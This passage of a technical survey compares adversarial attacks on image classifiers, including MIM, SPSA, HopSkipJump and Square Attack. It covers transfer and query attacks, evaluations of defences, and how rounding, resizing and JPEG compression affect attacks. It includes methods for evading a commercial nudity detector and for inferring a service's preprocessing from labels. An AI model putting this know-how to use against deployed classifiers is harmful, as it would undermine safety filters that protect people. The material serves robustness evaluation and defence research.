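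MIM transferred better than I-FGSM on ImageNet but not on CIFAR-10. Dong, Fu and colleagues suggest that I-FGSM overfits more easily on ImageNet because the images are larger. The surrogate may also explain the difference. On ImageNet it was an undefended ResNet-152, so the two experiments differed in the surrogate's training as well as in image size.

The same problem affects a study of scanned documents by Fronteau, Paran and Shabou (2023), *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness on Document Image Classification*. They attacked two classifiers that sort pages into 16 types, such as emails and advertisements. MIM, run on an adversarially trained surrogate with a budget of 0.02, reduced the accuracy of an undefended EfficientNet only from 90.8% to 83.9%, while SPSA reduced it to 2.5%. On an undefended ResNet-50, MIM reduced accuracy from 89.0% to 81.7%, and SPSA reduced it to 39.7%.

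The size of the gap is uncertain because Fronteau and colleagues give SPSA's budget as 0.02 in one place and 0.10 in another. MIM left both classifiers with less than 1% accuracy when it used the target's own gradient and a budget of 0.02, so the weak transfer results reflect a mismatch between surrogate and target, not documents that are hard to attack. SPSA avoids this mismatch by querying the target itself.

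### Where MIM stands among transfer attacks

In the February 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues ran MIM and many of its successors with a ResNet-50 as the surrogate model, a perturbation budget of 16/255 and ten steps. The table gives some of their success rates in percent. The last column is the average over all seven undefended targets, calculated from their results.

| Attack | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | ViT | Swin | Average of seven |
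|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 | 15.7 | 19.6 |
| FGSM | 54.6 | 32.8 | 11.9 | 19.4 | 28.5 |
| MIM | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 | 28.1 | 34.3 |
| GRA | 84.6 | 81.9 | 46.3 | 70.9 | 71.7 |
| MEF | 95.3 | 91.4 | 68.4 | 88.3 | 86.7 |
| OPS | 98.8 | 98.7 | 90.6 | 96.3 | 96.5 |

The published average for MIM, 38.3%, includes its 99.9% success on the surrogate, which is not transfer. Without the surrogate, the average falls to 33.1% over twelve targets, five of them defended. The same correction lowers the average for OPS by less than one point, so the published averages understate the gap between MIM and the best attacks.

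MIM's lead over FGSM is also much smaller than in the original experiments, at 6 points instead of 24. This may be partly because the benchmark includes vision transformers such as ViT and Swin, which process a picture as a sequence of patches. MIM reached only 14.5% on ViT, and some of that may come from pictures that ViT misclassified without any attack.

GRA averages the gradients at several points around the current image and takes smaller steps where the gradient's sign keeps changing. OPS applies random transformations and perturbations and combines the resulting gradients. As with EMI-FGSM and VMI-FGSM, some of the advantage of both methods comes from extra computation, which is usually practical for an attacker who works offline.

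Newer attacks also build on MIM. The benchmark uses it as the default base for most methods that transform the picture or change the loss. Zheng and colleagues tested 98 pairs of transfer attacks. The best pair, at 78.5%, combined SIA, which applies different transformations to different blocks of the picture, with the logit averaging that Dong and colleagues introduced alongside MIM. A modern evaluation can therefore use MIM's momentum update as part of a much stronger attack than MIM alone.

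The number of steps in MIM needs to be chosen carefully. Dong and colleagues tested up to ten, and Zheng and colleagues found that ten worked best. With the step size fixed, MIM's success rate fell when they ran it for 50 steps, whereas most other transfer attacks levelled off. They attribute the drop to the accumulation of old gradients. With μ = 1, the fiftieth gradient is only one of fifty equally weighted terms, so it can do little to correct the direction. Changing the step size brought the success rate at 50 steps back to about the ten-step level or higher.

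A convolutional surrogate can sometimes fool a transformer, despite the low figures for transformers. Zheng and colleagues tested twelve networks against one another using two other transfer attacks. Transfer was substantial between variants of the same architecture, but otherwise architecture did not reliably predict success. For example, transfer was good between ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, and Swin, a transformer. A better predictor was how closely the changes that fooled the surrogate resembled those that fooled the target. Measuring this resemblance directly requires access to the target, so an attacker who cannot query it can only guess which surrogate will work best.

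### Newer attacks that use queries

BlackboxBench covers 29 query-based attacks and 30 transfer attacks published between 2017 and 2023. These include HopSkipJump, MIM and NES, a close relative of SPSA, but not SPSA itself. The benchmark ranks attacks within each category and tests the two categories on different sets of images, so it does not directly compare MIM, a transfer attack, with HopSkipJump, a query-based one.

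Zheng and colleagues tracked how quickly each label-only attack shrank the change to the image as queries increased against an undefended ResNet-50. QEBA, PSBA and NonLinear-BA, which keep HopSkipJump's framework but choose their probes differently, shrank it at similar rates. RayS, which searches over the signs of the change instead of estimating the boundary's normal, shrank it very quickly.

For untargeted ℓ∞ attacks with a limit of 10,000 queries, random searches such as RayS generally needed fewer queries than methods that estimate a gradient. A likely reason is that HopSkipJump's ℓ∞ version uses queries to estimate a whole direction and then keeps only the signs of its components. The 2026 sign search by Liu, Zhang and colleagues and the 2025 attack by Xu and colleagues are too recent to be included in BlackboxBench.

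Zheng and colleagues measured how hard a model was to fool by dividing the average number of queries by the success rate. For most query-based attacks, ResNet-50 and VGG-19 were easier to fool than ConvNeXt or ViT by this measure. HopSkipJump's original ImageNet results therefore come from one of these easier targets. In pictures of the decision boundaries, the harder models had larger, less fragmented regions for each class. These pictures cover only two-dimensional slices through a few photographs, so they are weak evidence that these regions explain the difference.

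NES was the only score-based attack that did not reach 100% success at a perturbation budget of 32/255. Random searches such as Square Attack reached high success rates with fewer queries. SPSA estimates the gradient in almost the same way as NES, so an evaluator with a limited number of queries should probably not rely on it alone.

### Using a surrogate to guide the queries

The best query-based attacks in BlackboxBench are hybrids that combine queries with a surrogate model. Zheng and colleagues rank MCG first among attacks that use scores, with PRGF close behind, and CISA first among those that use only labels.

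A surrogate's gradient can save queries even when it is poorly aligned with the target's gradient. Suppose the cosine between the two is 0.1. On a linear score, SPSA would need about 1,500 random directions, or 3,000 queries, to find an equally good direction on an ImageNet picture. The attacker can get this direction from the surrogate without querying the target. Two queries along it then measure how fast the target's margin changes, which determines whether to move forwards or backwards. If the surrogate is useless, the measured slope is close to zero and the attacker has used only two queries.

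The attacker can then improve the estimate with random directions at right angles to the surrogate's gradient. If the attacker weights the two parts correctly, the squares of their cosines almost add up, so another 1,500 directions would raise the cosine from 0.10 to about 0.14. PRGF similarly uses the surrogate's gradient as prior information about the target's. Other hybrids first try examples made on the surrogate and query further only if these fail.

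Label-only attacks can use a surrogate in similar ways. The Biased Boundary Attack, which Chen and colleagues discuss as an alternative to their own method, mixes smooth noise with the surrogate's gradient instead of making purely random changes. CISA also uses a surrogate to approximate the target's gradient. In BlackboxBench, CISA reduced the size of the change fastest during the first queries, when HopSkipJump's estimates are least accurate.

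HopSkipJump could also start from a successful MIM example instead of noise. With a budget of 16/255, that example is at most an ℓ2 distance of 24.3 from a 224 × 224 original. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the Boundary Attack started from the same kind of noise as HopSkipJump and was still at a median distance of 36.9 after 1,000 queries. HopSkipJump could therefore start much closer to the original, although the MIM example may lead it to a different part of the boundary, not necessarily the nearest.

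Hybrid attacks assume the attacker has both query access and a suitable surrogate, so they do not replace SPSA and HopSkipJump in every evaluation. Their advantage over query-only attacks would probably shrink if the target were trained on private data.

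## Tests on defended classifiers

A defence can make an attack fail by removing the adversarial examples within the budget or by making them hard to find. The attack finds nothing in either case, so a failure is much harder to interpret than a success.

### Obscurity

Uesato and colleagues put a number on the difference. A model's true adversarial risk, L, is its average loss when every picture receives the worst change within the budget. Nobody can compute this for a large network, because it would mean searching every allowed change. An evaluation therefore runs some attack f and records the loss at the input the attack returns. The average of these losses is the measured risk, L̂(f), and the gap between the two is the model's obscurity to that attack:

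Obscurity(f) = L − L̂(f)

If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the risk is one minus the accuracy. Suppose a classifier has 75% accuracy under one attack and 10% under a second. The first evaluation measured a risk of 25%, but the true risk is at least 90%, so the model's obscurity to the first attack is at least 65 percentage points.

Both figures are lower bounds on the risk. Any attack, strong or weak, returns a single input from the allowed set, and the loss there cannot exceed the largest loss in the set. Testing more pictures reduces the sampling error in L̂ but not the obscurity. Running a second attack can reduce the obscurity. If the evaluator counts a picture as broken when either attack breaks it, the lower bound may rise but cannot fall. An upper bound requires a different method, such as formal verification, which proves that no change within the budget alters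 the label.

Since obscurity can't be computed either, Uesato and colleagues suggest asking whether the attack would find adversarial examples if the model had them. The design of the defence is often enough to answer this. They picked four defences where they expected the answer to be no, and one where they expected yes.

### Four defences that failed and one that held

The table gives each defended model's accuracy in a replication of its original test and then under the attack Uesato and colleagues chose. They tested PixelDefend and adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, and the other defenses on ImageNet with a budget of 2/255.

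| Defence | Original test | Accuracy | New attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | Transfer from the undefended model | 15% | SPSA | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Transfer from the undefended model | 75% | SPSA | about 10% |
| Guided denoiser | Transfer from the undefended model | 75% | PGD | 0% |
| Random resizing | Transfer from 21 fixed resizings | 36% | Gradient descent on the average margin | about 1% |
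| Adversarial training | PGD | 47% | SPSA | 51% |

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard white-box test. It resembles I-FGSM but starts at a random point, and after each step it clips the perturbation to keep it within the budget.

JPEG compression rounds away fine detail, which leaves the defended model without a usable gradient. The original test used adversarial examples made on the classifier without compression. SPSA queried the complete system, including the compression, and reduced its accuracy to zero. Uesato and colleagues add that a defense can remove a model's gradient without removing any adversarial examples, for instance by replacing the softmax with a hard maximum that gives the top class 1 and every other class 0. That change would also defeat SPSA, because the scores would no longer vary between queries. HopSkipJump would be unaffected, since the labels would stay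 the same.

PixelDefend "purifies" each input before classifying it. A second network estimates how probable a picture is, and an optimisation procedure changes the input, by up to 16/255 per value, to make it more probable. A gradient attack would have to backpropagate through every step of this procedure, and the gradient vanishes. SPSA needs only the output scores. The 10% figure is less certain than the others, because purification is so slow that Uesato and colleagues tested only 100 pictures instead of the usual 1,000. They also used a faster, gradient-based version of the defence instead of the original pixel-by-pixel one. The slowness may also make the defence look stronger than it is, since a longer attack might have broken some of the remaining pictures.

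Gradient attacks broke the other two defences without SPSA. The guided denoiser is a network that cleans the picture so that the classifier's logits return to what they were before the attack. It won the defence competition at NIPS 2017 against more than 100 attacks designed without knowledge of which defence they would face. Its original "white-box" test used adversarial examples transferred from the undefended classifier. But a denoiser followed by a classifier is a longer network with an ordinary gradient, and PGD on the whole network reduced accuracy from 75% to 0%. The transfer examples had failed because the denoiser made the target different enough from the surrogate, not because it masked gradients.

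Random resizing, the runner-up in the same competition, resizes and pads each picture by a random amount. Its designers tested it by attacking 21 fixed resizings together, and the resulting adversarial examples presumably overfitted to those 21. Uesato and colleagues instead drew a new random resizing at every step and followed the gradient of the average margin.

They also tested a detector that uses the same probability model as PixelDefend to reject improbable pictures. With a threshold that rejected 1% of ordinary pictures, it caught 99.7% of standard PGD examples. They then added the picture's improbability to the quantity that PGD minimises, and the detector caught none. As with the denoiser, the first attack was optimised against only part of the system. For this reason, published evaluation checklists now include attacks adapted to the defence.

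Adversarial training was the exception. Earlier work had shown that training on one-step adversarial examples can mask a network's gradients, so Uesato and colleagues used SPSA to check whether training on PGD examples had done the same. If the gradient at a single point had been misleading, SPSA, which measures differences over a finite distance, should have found examples that PGD missed. SPSA alone succeeded on only 0.2% of the pictures, and PGD alone on about 4%. Counting the successes of both attacks lowers the accuracy from 47% under PGD to 46.8%. The two attacks also reached similar margins on almost every picture.

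Uesato and colleagues call this evidence "far from conclusive". Both attacks follow a downward slope from a nearby starting point, so both could miss an adversarial example in a separate region. SPSA's failure still supported the PGD result, because the evaluator suspected that the gradient was misleading and SPSA could have confirmed that suspicion.

### MIM against ensemble adversarial training

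A model trained on its own adversarial examples may still be vulnerable to those made on other models. Ensemble adversarial training defends specifically against these transfer attacks by adding examples made on other, fixed models to the training data. Dong and colleagues tested MIM on three ImageNet networks trained this way.

"Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum" held out each of three defended networks in turn and attacked the other six models in its collection, using 20 steps and a perturbation limit of 16/255. The resulting MIM images fooled the held-out networks 37.6%, 40.3% and 23.3% of the time, compared with 18.6%, 18.7% and 9.9% for I-FGSM. All the images had been classified correctly before the attack, so these rates don't include ordinary classification errors.

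The best single surrogate, always an undefended one, had reached 26.1%, 21.7% and 15.7% on the same three targets. The ensemble did better, but it had more surrogates, and two of them were defended networks with the same kind of training as the target. The experiment does not show how much each difference contributed.

Under an ℓ2 budget, the same ensembles fooled the held-out networks between 56% and 67% of the time. The budget equalled the ℓ2 norm of a change of 16/255 to every pixel value, but the attack could distribute it unevenly, so a network that resisted 77% of the ℓ∞ examples resisted only 44% of the ℓ2 ones. Neither figure measures how often a white-box attack on the target would have succeeded.

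### HopSkipJump against masked, random and missing gradients

Chen and colleagues tested HopSkipJump on four defences for MNIST, whose images have 784 grey values. They counted an attack as successful within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.3 (about 76 brightness levels per pixel) or an ℓ2 distance of 3. These changes are large, but the digit usually remains readable.

The first defence, defensive distillation, trains one network to reproduce another's output probabilities. The trained network tends to produce very large logits, which push the probability of the top class so close to 1 that the gradient of the cross-entropy almost disappears. Multiplying all the logits by 100 would have the same effect without changing any label. HopSkipJump uses only labels, and it succeeded within the ℓ∞ limit on 86% of pictures after 1,000 queries and on 99% after 50,000. SPSA should also work despite the large logits,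 because it uses the margin, which grows with them.

Region-based classification draws random points from a small cube around the input, classifies each one and returns the majority label. HopSkipJump was less effective against this defence at first, because the same picture near the boundary can receive different labels on different queries, which misleads the binary search. Chen and colleagues made the search much coarser, stopping at 0.01 of the line instead of the usual 0.00005 or less. With 2,000 queries, the attack then succeeded on 82% of pictures under the ℓ∞ limit and 93% under the ℓ2 limit. With 10,000 to 50,000 queries, it did about as well as a white-box attack designed for such defences.

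The adversarially trained model again resisted attack well. After 50,000 queries, HopSkipJump had succeeded on only 11.0% of pictures, compared with 7.4% for I-FGSM with full access to the model. It is a warning sign when a label-only attack beats a gradient attack on the same model, since the gradient contains far more information than the labels. The cause may be gradient masking or a weak gradient attack. A weak attack is at least as likely here, because stronger white-box attacks had reduced the same public model's accuracy to about the same level as HopSkipJump did, 87.58%.

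The last defence has no gradient. It turns every pixel black or white according to a threshold and passes the result to a random forest. With the threshold at 0.1, HopSkipJump got about 96% of its examples within the ℓ2 limit of 3 in 1,000 queries. The limit is easy to meet at this threshold, because raising all 784 pixels by 0.1 turns the whole background white and has an ℓ2 length of only 2.8. With the threshold at 0.5, the same limit allows an attacker to switch only about 36 fully black or white pixels. HopSkipJump then needed 3,000 queries to reach a median distance of 3 and 25,000 to succeed on 99% of pictures. The Boundary Attack was still at a median distance of 5 after 25,000 queries.

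Chen and colleagues conclude that HopSkipJump works despite masked, random or missing gradients, and they recommend it as a first test of a new defence. The recommendation is sensible because the attack needs little computation and, for most defences, no adaptation. They also warn that label-only attacks may not work on a classifier that outputs "unknown" when its confidence is low, because it has a wide band between its classes. All four defences were for MNIST, where both attacking and defending are easier than on photographs.

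### Square Attack takes over from SPSA

SPSA at its original settings is too slow to run on every new defence. In 2020, Croce and Hein combined four attacks into AutoAttack, a standard test that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically. A third also uses gradients but searches for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the classifier's output scores and serves the same purpose as SPSA did in the evaluation by Uesato and colleagues.

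Square Attack does not estimate a gradient. It starts with a change that already uses the full ℓ∞ budget and then repeats a simple trial:

1. Choose a square at a random position in the picture.
2. Set the change inside the square to +ε or −ε, at random for each colour channel.
3. Query the target, and keep the new square only if the margin has fallen.

The squares in Square Attack become smaller as the attack proceeds. Each trial takes one query, and there is no probe length δ that could be too short to reach past a flat region. All the changes are at the limits of the budget, which suits ℓ∞ attacks because successful changes tend to end up there. AutoAttack allows Square Attack 5,000 queries per image, while SPSA at its original settings uses 16,384 for a single step.

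AutoAttack runs Square Attack last, on the images that survived the gradient attacks. If Square Attack breaks many of them, the evaluator has reason to suspect gradient masking, but if it breaks hardly any, the gradient attacks have passed the same kind of check SPSA provided for adversarial training. A defence that hides or flattens the scores can defeat both Square Attack and the gradient attacks, so a label-only attack and a transfer attack are still useful.

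RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for defended image classifiers, ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 for ImageNet. When Croce and colleagues launched it in 2020, they accepted only models that had usable gradients, gave deterministic outputs and ran no optimisation procedure on each input. These rules exclude JPEG compression, random resizing and PixelDefend, the kinds of defence for which a fixed set of attacks is least reliable. An adversarially trained network's rank is therefore fairly trustworthy, but no equivalent ranking exists for the defences where SPSA was most useful.

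### MIM and Square Attack on recent defences

Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, took models from this leaderboard and attacked them with methods whose designers had mostly tested them on undefended targets. They used 5,000 ImageNet pictures and a budget of 4/255. The transfer attacks ran on an undefended surrogate. Success meant that the attack changed the model's answer, which keeps ordinary mistakes out of the figures. Neither HopSkipJump nor SPSA took part, but SignFlip, another label-only attack, did. The table gives success rates in percent:

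| Adversarially trained target | MIM | SignFlip | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 20.6 | 50.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.7 | 4.3 | 16.1 | 43.8 |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 1.3 | 3.8 | 15.1 | 42.9 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.5 | 1.4 | 8.6 | 26.0 |
| Swin-L | 0.6 | 1.7 | 8.7 | 26.0 |

The first three models use plain adversarial training. The last two add large-scale pretraining and heavy data augmentation.

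On an undefended ResNet-50, MIM succeeded more than 40% of the time with the same budget. An evaluator who ran only MIM on the defended one would report a risk of 1.7%, but white-box attacks show that the risk is at least 43.8%. The defended network's obscurity to MIM is therefore at least 42 points, although it does not mask its gradients in any obvious way. Obscurity depends on the attack as well as the model, so transfer attacks can largely fail on a model that has no obscurity to PGD.

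Square Attack comes closer but still finds only slightly more than a third of the adversarial examples that AutoAttack finds. It would be a poor measure of these models' robustness on its own, but the low count doesn't make it a bad check on the gradient attacks, because a check only has to find examples they miss.

Djilani and colleagues conclude that defences that do well against AutoAttack, the strongest white-box test available, generally do well against black-box attacks too. The one clear exception was the model ranked second on the AutoAttack leaderboard, which mixes the outputs of a defended and an undefended network. MIM fooled it more often than it fooled the much older networks with plain adversarial training, probably because the undefended half resembles the surrogate. A transfer attack can therefore reveal differences between models that AutoAttack does not, even when the transfer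 attack's success rate is low.

The choice of surrogate explains part of MIM's weakness in the table. When Djilani and colleagues replaced the undefended surrogate with an adversarially trained one, success rates on defended targets rose by an average of about six percentage points across attacks. Against Swin-L, for instance, the success rate of the GHOST attack rose from 0.5% to 8.2%, and that of BASES, which uses queries to weight an ensemble of surrogates, rose from 1.3% to 12.6%. On an undefended target, defended surrogates did worse by an average of 35 points. Gradients compared over 1,000 images fit this pattern, since those of defended targets were more similar to those of defended surrogates than to those of undefended ones, even across very different architectures.

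This also supports the earlier suspicion that MIM transferred weakly to the undefended CIFAR-10 and document classifiers because the surrogate was adversarially trained. An attacker who does not know how the target was trained has reason to try both adversarially and normally trained surrogates.

### Attack successes that are ordinary mistakes

In the February 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, MIM had a 40.6% success rate against an adversarially trained network, with an undefended ResNet-50 as the surrogate. This rate is higher than in the results above partly because the budget is four times larger, at 16/255, and partly because the benchmark also counts mistakes the target would have made without an attack.

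The table gives figures, in percent, for three other attacks against the benchmark's five defences. OPS is the strongest attack in the benchmark.

| Defence | I-FGSM | MIM | OPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 39.7 | 40.6 | 60.9 |
| Guided denoiser | 5.9 | 17.9 | 98.1 |
| Randomized smoothing (a vote over noisy copies) | 26.2 | 27.4 | 69.4 |
| NRP (a network that purifies the picture) | 42.3 | 58.5 | 92.5 |
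| DiffPure (purification by a diffusion model) | 8.7 | 13.3 | 88.9 |

Against adversarial training, MIM and I-FGSM, which transfers worst, differ by only nine pictures in 1,000. FGSM scores 40.0%, and the lowest figure for any untargeted attack is 38.4%. Such different attacks would be unlikely to produce such similar results if their examples were causing the errors. Most of the 40.6% is probably clean error (mistakes on unaltered pictures), although Wang and colleagues do not report the clean error.

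A rough check against *RobustBlack* suggests the same. Its adversarially trained ResNet-50 keeps about 35% accuracy on the leaderboard, while AutoAttack succeeds 43.8% of the time. If that rate refers to pictures the model first classified correctly, the two figures are consistent only if the model misclassifies about 38% of pictures without any attack. The benchmark model may be different, but a clean error that high is plausible for adversarial training on ImageNet.

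Randomized smoothing has the same problem, with MIM scoring just 1.2 points above I-FGSM. One attack scored only 1.4% against the guided denoiser, so the denoiser's clean error must be small, and MIM caused most of the errors in its 17.9% score.

Targeted results largely avoid this difficulty, since a classifier rarely gives an unaltered picture the wrong label the attacker chose. Against adversarial training, nearly all the targeted attacks in the benchmark succeed 0.3% of the time or less, but OPS succeeds 45.2% of the time. Adversarial training therefore does not stop every transfer attack at this budget, even when the surrogate is undefended, though MIM is far too weak to demonstrate this.

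In 2018, it took white-box access to show that the denoiser offered no real robustness. Eight years later, the best transfer attack shows this without any access to the defended model, while the denoiser still appears mostly robust against MIM. The benchmark's budget of 16/255 is eight times the 2/255 at which PGD had already reduced the accuracy to zero.

### Training that helps against one attack and hurts against another

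A model can be more robust than another to transfer attacks but less robust to query attacks. In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, Zimmer and Karame (2025) varied ordinary training settings, such as the learning rate (the size of each weight update), batch size and weight decay, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Lowering the learning rate improved robustness to transfer attacks by up to 64%, while raising it improved robustness to query attacks by up to 28%.

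They explain both effects by smoothness, which they measure by the largest curvature σ of the loss as the input changes. A higher learning rate tends to produce a smoother model. For query attacks they use an existing lower bound on the change an attacker needs:

‖δ‖ ≥ c/‖g‖ − 2σc²/‖g‖³

Here c is how much the loss must rise before the label changes, and g is the gradient of the loss at the picture. With c = 1 and a gradient of length 2, a curvature of 0.5 gives a bound of 0.375, and a curvature of 1.5 gives 0.125. The guaranteed minimum perturbation is therefore larger for the smoother model. The inequality applies to any attack, with or without queries.

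Zimmer and Karame argue that less smooth targets resist transfer because surrogates are usually smooth, so the two models' gradients point in different directions. They support this with an upper bound on the probability of transfer, which falls as the gradients become less similar. But a less smooth target also has higher curvature, which directly raises the bound. Their claim therefore holds only if the loss of similarity outweighs the effect of curvature. The experiments suggest that it does, but the formula alone does not show it.

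If the explanation is right, the low learning rate protects the target by making it unlike the attacker's surrogates, but also allows its adversarial examples to lie closer to the original pictures. An evaluator who compared two such models with MIM alone could prefer the one that is easier to fool with queries. Zimmer and Karame also searched for settings that improve both kinds of robustness, and reported combinations that compare well with adversarial training and JPEG compression. The gains were largest for models trained and run across several machines.

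### Getting more out of a failed attack

One proposal is to estimate transfer risk by attacking a set of surrogates, some chosen because they resemble the target and others because they do not, and combining the results. An evaluator can choose these surrogates better than an outside attacker can, because measuring the resemblance requires access to the target.

In *RobustBlack*, the choice of surrogate alone changes Swin-L's estimated risk under BASES about tenfold, from 1.3% with undefended surrogates to 12.6% with defended ones. But AutoAttack puts the risk at 26% or more, so even the higher estimate is less than half of that. The attack method matters just as much. From the same ResNet-50 surrogate, MIM fooled the guided denoiser 17.9% of the time, while OPS fooled it 98.1% of the time. An evaluator who chose surrogates carefully in 2018 but used MIM would still have badly underestimated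 what a later attacker could do.

The combined result is a lower bound, as with any attack. Extending it to untried surrogates is a statistical prediction that depends on future attackers using models and methods similar to those in the test. An upper bound like the one from Zimmer and Karame doesn't solve this problem, because it contains the largest gradient, the largest curvature and the greatest gradient similarity over all possible inputs, and a sample of images can only give lower limits for these. It also holds only when ε is small enough.

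*Contract And Conquer*, from March 2026, aims to replace the usual trial and error of black-box attacks with a search that provably finds an adversarial example. The value of this guarantee depends on its assumptions, some of which are unavoidable. For example, a classifier that labels every picture "tabby" has no adversarial examples for pictures of tabbies, so no search can be guaranteed to find one within a fixed budget for every target classifier. The proof has to assume that an example exists, or allow the search to go as far from the original as necessary.

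It also has to limit how irregular the target can be. Otherwise, an adversarial example could be a single isolated point, which any finite number of queries could miss. Even trying only the corners of an ℓ∞ budget, where every value is raised or lowered by ε, would take 2^150,528 queries for an ImageNet picture.

A known limit on how fast the margin can change makes it much easier to rule out nearby adversarial examples. If the margin is 1.5 and can change by at most 0.1 per unit of ℓ2 distance, one query proves that no adversarial example exists within a distance of 15. This proof depends heavily on the 0.1 limit, which an attacker outside the system cannot verify. If the true limit were 50, the same margin would rule out adversarial examples only within a distance of 0.03.

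An evaluator who owns the target may be able to establish such a limit for an ordinary network, but could then also use formal verification. No such limit holds for JPEG compression, random resizing or a random forest, because they have jumps or random answers. If a guaranteed search fails on such a target, the evaluator learns that at least one assumption is false, but can't tell from outside whether the target lacks an adversarial example or smoothness.

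## How rounding, noise and query limits change the attacks

Laboratory tests usually run the target on the experimenter's own machine, where it receives every input exactly as the attack computed it, always gives the same answer to the same input, and can be queried for free. A deployed system may round, resize or compress the picture first, give answers that vary at random, limit or charge for queries, and monitor for attacks.

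### Rounding to 256 levels

Ordinary image files store each value as one of 256 brightness levels. On a scale from 0 to 1, neighbouring levels are 1/255, or about 0.0039, apart. A value that lies on a level has to change by about half that, 0.002, before it rounds to a different level.

HopSkipJump's probes are far too short to survive rounding. At a distance of 9.75, the ImageNet median after 1,000 queries, a probe typically changes each value by only 0.00000017, about 1/12,000 of the change needed. If the attacker saves x(t) as an image file and probes around it, every probe rounds back to the same file. All the labels are then equal, so the average contains no information about the direction of the boundary.

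An attacker who keeps x(t) unrounded and lets the service round each query does little better. After rounding, a probe can change only the few values that already lie almost exactly halfway between two levels. If the values are spread evenly between levels, each probe changes about five of the 150,528. These always come from the same small group, so the attacker learns nothing about the rest of the picture.

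Binary search has the same problem. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, note that the label-only attacks they studied use a search tolerance orders of magnitude finer than the smallest change an image file can store. They had to coarsen the search to 1/255 when they attacked a commercial nudity detector, and they think the coarser search is why the detector was harder to fool than their laboratory models.

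Longer probes can help while the change is still large. Moving every value of an ImageNet picture by one level takes an ℓ2 length of 1.5, about a sixth of the distance of 9.75, and the boundary may still be fairly flat over that length. After 20,000 queries the median distance was 0.84, so the same probe would be longer than the distance to the original. The longer probes that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues introduced for noisy targets show the same pattern on CIFAR-10. They change each value by about a hundredth of the current distance, which is 1.4 levels at HopSkipJump's median distance after 1,000 queries but only a third of a level after 20,000.

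Rounding can also make a finished adversarial example fail. It shifts an ImageNet picture in an essentially random direction, which moves it about 0.001 towards or away from the boundary. HopSkipJump's examples lie much closer to the boundary than that, so roughly half of them would regain the correct label when saved. An evaluator should therefore check the label after saving the picture.

Rounding pixel values doesn't erase SPSA's probes at the original settings. With δ = 0.01, each value moves by 2.55 levels, which rounds to three levels up or down if the value started on a whole level. The 2019 benchmark by Dong, Fu and colleagues used δ = 0.001, about a quarter of a level, so its probes would round back to the starting picture. Rounded scores are a bigger problem for SPSA, as Bhagoji and colleagues showed in tests with two-decimal probabilities. The nudity detector gives each picture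 a grade from 1 to 5, which is hardly more useful to SPSA than a label.

MIM computes every step on the surrogate at full precision and sends the target only the finished image. Rounding then changes each pixel value by at most half a level, while the usual budget is 16 levels. Because MIM also does not seek out the target's decision boundary, such a small shift will rarely determine whether the example works.

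### Resizing, cropping and compression

Most image classifiers accept only one picture size, so a service that uses one crops or resizes each upload. In *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022) put common preprocessing steps in front of an ImageNet ResNet-18 and ran label-only attacks on the whole system. The table gives HopSkipJump's mean ℓ2 distance, measured on the picture the attacker uploads. The "adapted" columns give results for attackers who know the preprocessing.

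| Preprocessing | Untargeted, standard | Untargeted, adapted | Targeted, standard | Targeted, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | – | 32.2 | – |
| Cropping, 256 to 224 pixels | 4.2 | 3.6 | 38.2 | 32.9 |
| Resizing, 1,024 to 224 pixels, nearest neighbour | 16.5 | 3.7 | 153.4 | 33.3 |
| Resizing, 1,024 to 224 pixels, bilinear | 25.5 | 6.0 | 188.4 | 50.3 |
| Rounding to 16 levels | 9.7 | 3.1 | 63.7 | 39.3 |
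| JPEG compression, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 | 63.2 | 25.1 |

For cropping and resizing, the adapted attack works on the small picture that the classifier receives, then calculates the smallest change to the large picture that produces that small one. For rounding and JPEG compression, it applies the preprocessing to its own probes before sending them, so its average includes only changes that reach the classifier.

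The increase from resizing comes partly from how the change is measured. Nearest-neighbour resizing from 1,024 to 224 pixels keeps only one pixel in 21. The standard attack changes every pixel, and the changes to discarded pixels multiply the total by √21, or 4.6, which accounts for the whole rise from 3.6 to 16.5. The root-mean-square change per value is 2.4 levels in both cases, so the altered picture would look about as noisy as before. Bilinear resizing makes the standard attack worse even by this measure, at 3.7 levels. Rounding and JPEG compression do not change the size of the picture, so measurement does not explain their increases.

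An ℓ∞ budget limits each pixel separately, so changing the pixels that nearest-neighbour resizing discards doesn't reduce how much the attacker can change the others. Changes to discarded pixels also don't affect the target's answers, so they add no error to SPSA's estimate for the remaining pixels. Nearest-neighbour resizing should therefore hardly hinder SPSA or the ℓ∞ version of HopSkipJump, although Sitawarin and colleagues tested only ℓ2 attacks.

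Once the attacker adapted HopSkipJump to JPEG compression, it needed a smaller change to the image than it had needed without any preprocessing. The compression had hindered the standard attack without making the classifier more robust. An attacker using the standard version would not have discovered this by making more queries. With a related attack, QEBA, the size of the change levelled off after around 10,000 queries, and the standard version never caught up with the adapted one. Sitawarin and colleagues tuned every attack's settings for each kind of preprocessing, so poor settings do not explain the gap.

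An attacker can find out the preprocessing from labels alone. In the method of Sitawarin and colleagues, the attacker first looks for two pictures that differ by one level in a single pixel but receive different labels, which takes about 40 queries. Almost any further change is likely to give both pictures the same label. The attacker then guesses a preprocessing step, such as bilinear resizing to 224 pixels, and makes changes to both pictures that this step would remove completely. If the guess is right, the labels cannot change, so the attacker rejects the guess and tries another if they do.

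In tests on publicly hosted ImageNet models, the procedure needed an average of 52 queries to identify a crop, 70 to identify a JPEG quality setting and 632 to identify an arbitrary resizing. The average for resizing fell to 49 when the attacker considered only common settings. These are far fewer queries than HopSkipJump usually uses, and the attacker needs to make them only once per service rather than for each picture.

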